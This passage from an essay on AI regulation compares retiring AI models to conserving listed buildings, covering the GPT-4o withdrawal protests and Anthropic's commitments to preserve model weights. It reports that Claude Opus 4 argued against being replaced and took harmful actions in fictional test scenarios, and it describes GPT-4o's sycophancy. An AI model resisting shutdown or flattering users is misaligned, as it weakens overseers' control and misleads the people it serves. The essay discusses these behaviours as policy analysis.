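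A good process for changing a model can still produce a bad one. One GPT-4o update turned out to be sycophantic, though it had looked good in most of OpenAI's tests. Car manufacturers can judge many updates against fixed technical standards, such as a maximum stopping distance. AI developers have few standards that settled, so approval of their process should come with test limits they can't set themselves, as advance permission for medical software does.

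Vehicle records must also be kept for at least ten years after the manufacturer stops making that type, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by Lexploria. An AI regulator investigating an old harm would need the test results and log for Model A long after the developer had retired it. Heritage law is more useful on the separate question of whether anyone should also keep the model itself.

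### Retired models worth keeping

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. OpenAI brought it back for paying users, later explaining that some of them had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputed that figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, since the service has hundreds of millions of users. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

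The protesters wanted different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). Other users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and 6% of the posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Many objected to losing the choice. A business that lost a tool overnight needed proper notice, which ordinary consumer or contract law could require. But people who thought GPT-4o itself was worth keeping made the kind of argument conservationists make about buildings. They valued something that belonged to somebody else, and the owner had a commercial reason to get rid of it.

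A model's faults, like a listed building's, may be part of its character. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, the trait that went badly wrong in the April 2025 update. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and who regarded the attachment as a safety concern. A safety regulator might want to withdraw the model for the same trait its admirers want to save.

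This conflict can be hard to settle for a building, because an empty building decays and someone usually has to find a use for it. A model's files don't decay if the developer copies them from time to time. The developer can keep them in secure storage and let researchers use the model under supervision, without offering it to the public. The petition went further and asked OpenAI to release the weights under a non-commercial research licence, which would preserve the model very well but put it beyond anyone's control. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were already building their own versions, which may comfort them but, like a copy of a staircase, don't preserve the original.

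In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It said this would avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Two of its reasons for keeping retired models resemble reasons for conserving buildings, namely that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones.

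Anthropic's other two reasons for taking care over how it retires models have no parallel in heritage law. The first is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic thinks that handling retirement in ways models are less likely to object to may reduce this risk. The second and most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic therefore interviews models before retirement and records any preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its own retirement. If models do have morally relevant preferences or experiences, preserving a model would be for its own sake, whereas buildings are listed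 for the benefit of people.

Keeping the weights does not give anyone access to the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to keep them but wanted practical ways to keep past models in use. Anthropic's reason for not keeping every model available is cost, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and that others can apply for API access, but it makes no such promise for other models.

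A heritage rule for models could therefore be quite narrow. A developer could retire any model, but would need consent to delete the last copy. The rule would cover the whole certified version, not just the weights. The developer should also deposit an encrypted copy with a national archive, because a company's promise ends if the company fails, which is when its old files are most at risk. The Euston Arch was never rebuilt after its demolition, but a deposited model could be run again if somebody later found the money.

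Officials could be less selective with models than with buildings, because storing a model costs little and doesn't restrict what the developer does next. They would still have to decide which versions to keep. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name, and the sycophantic version of April 2025 was in use for only a few days. People studying how AI systems go wrong would probably choose to keep that version, though few of the model's admirers would.
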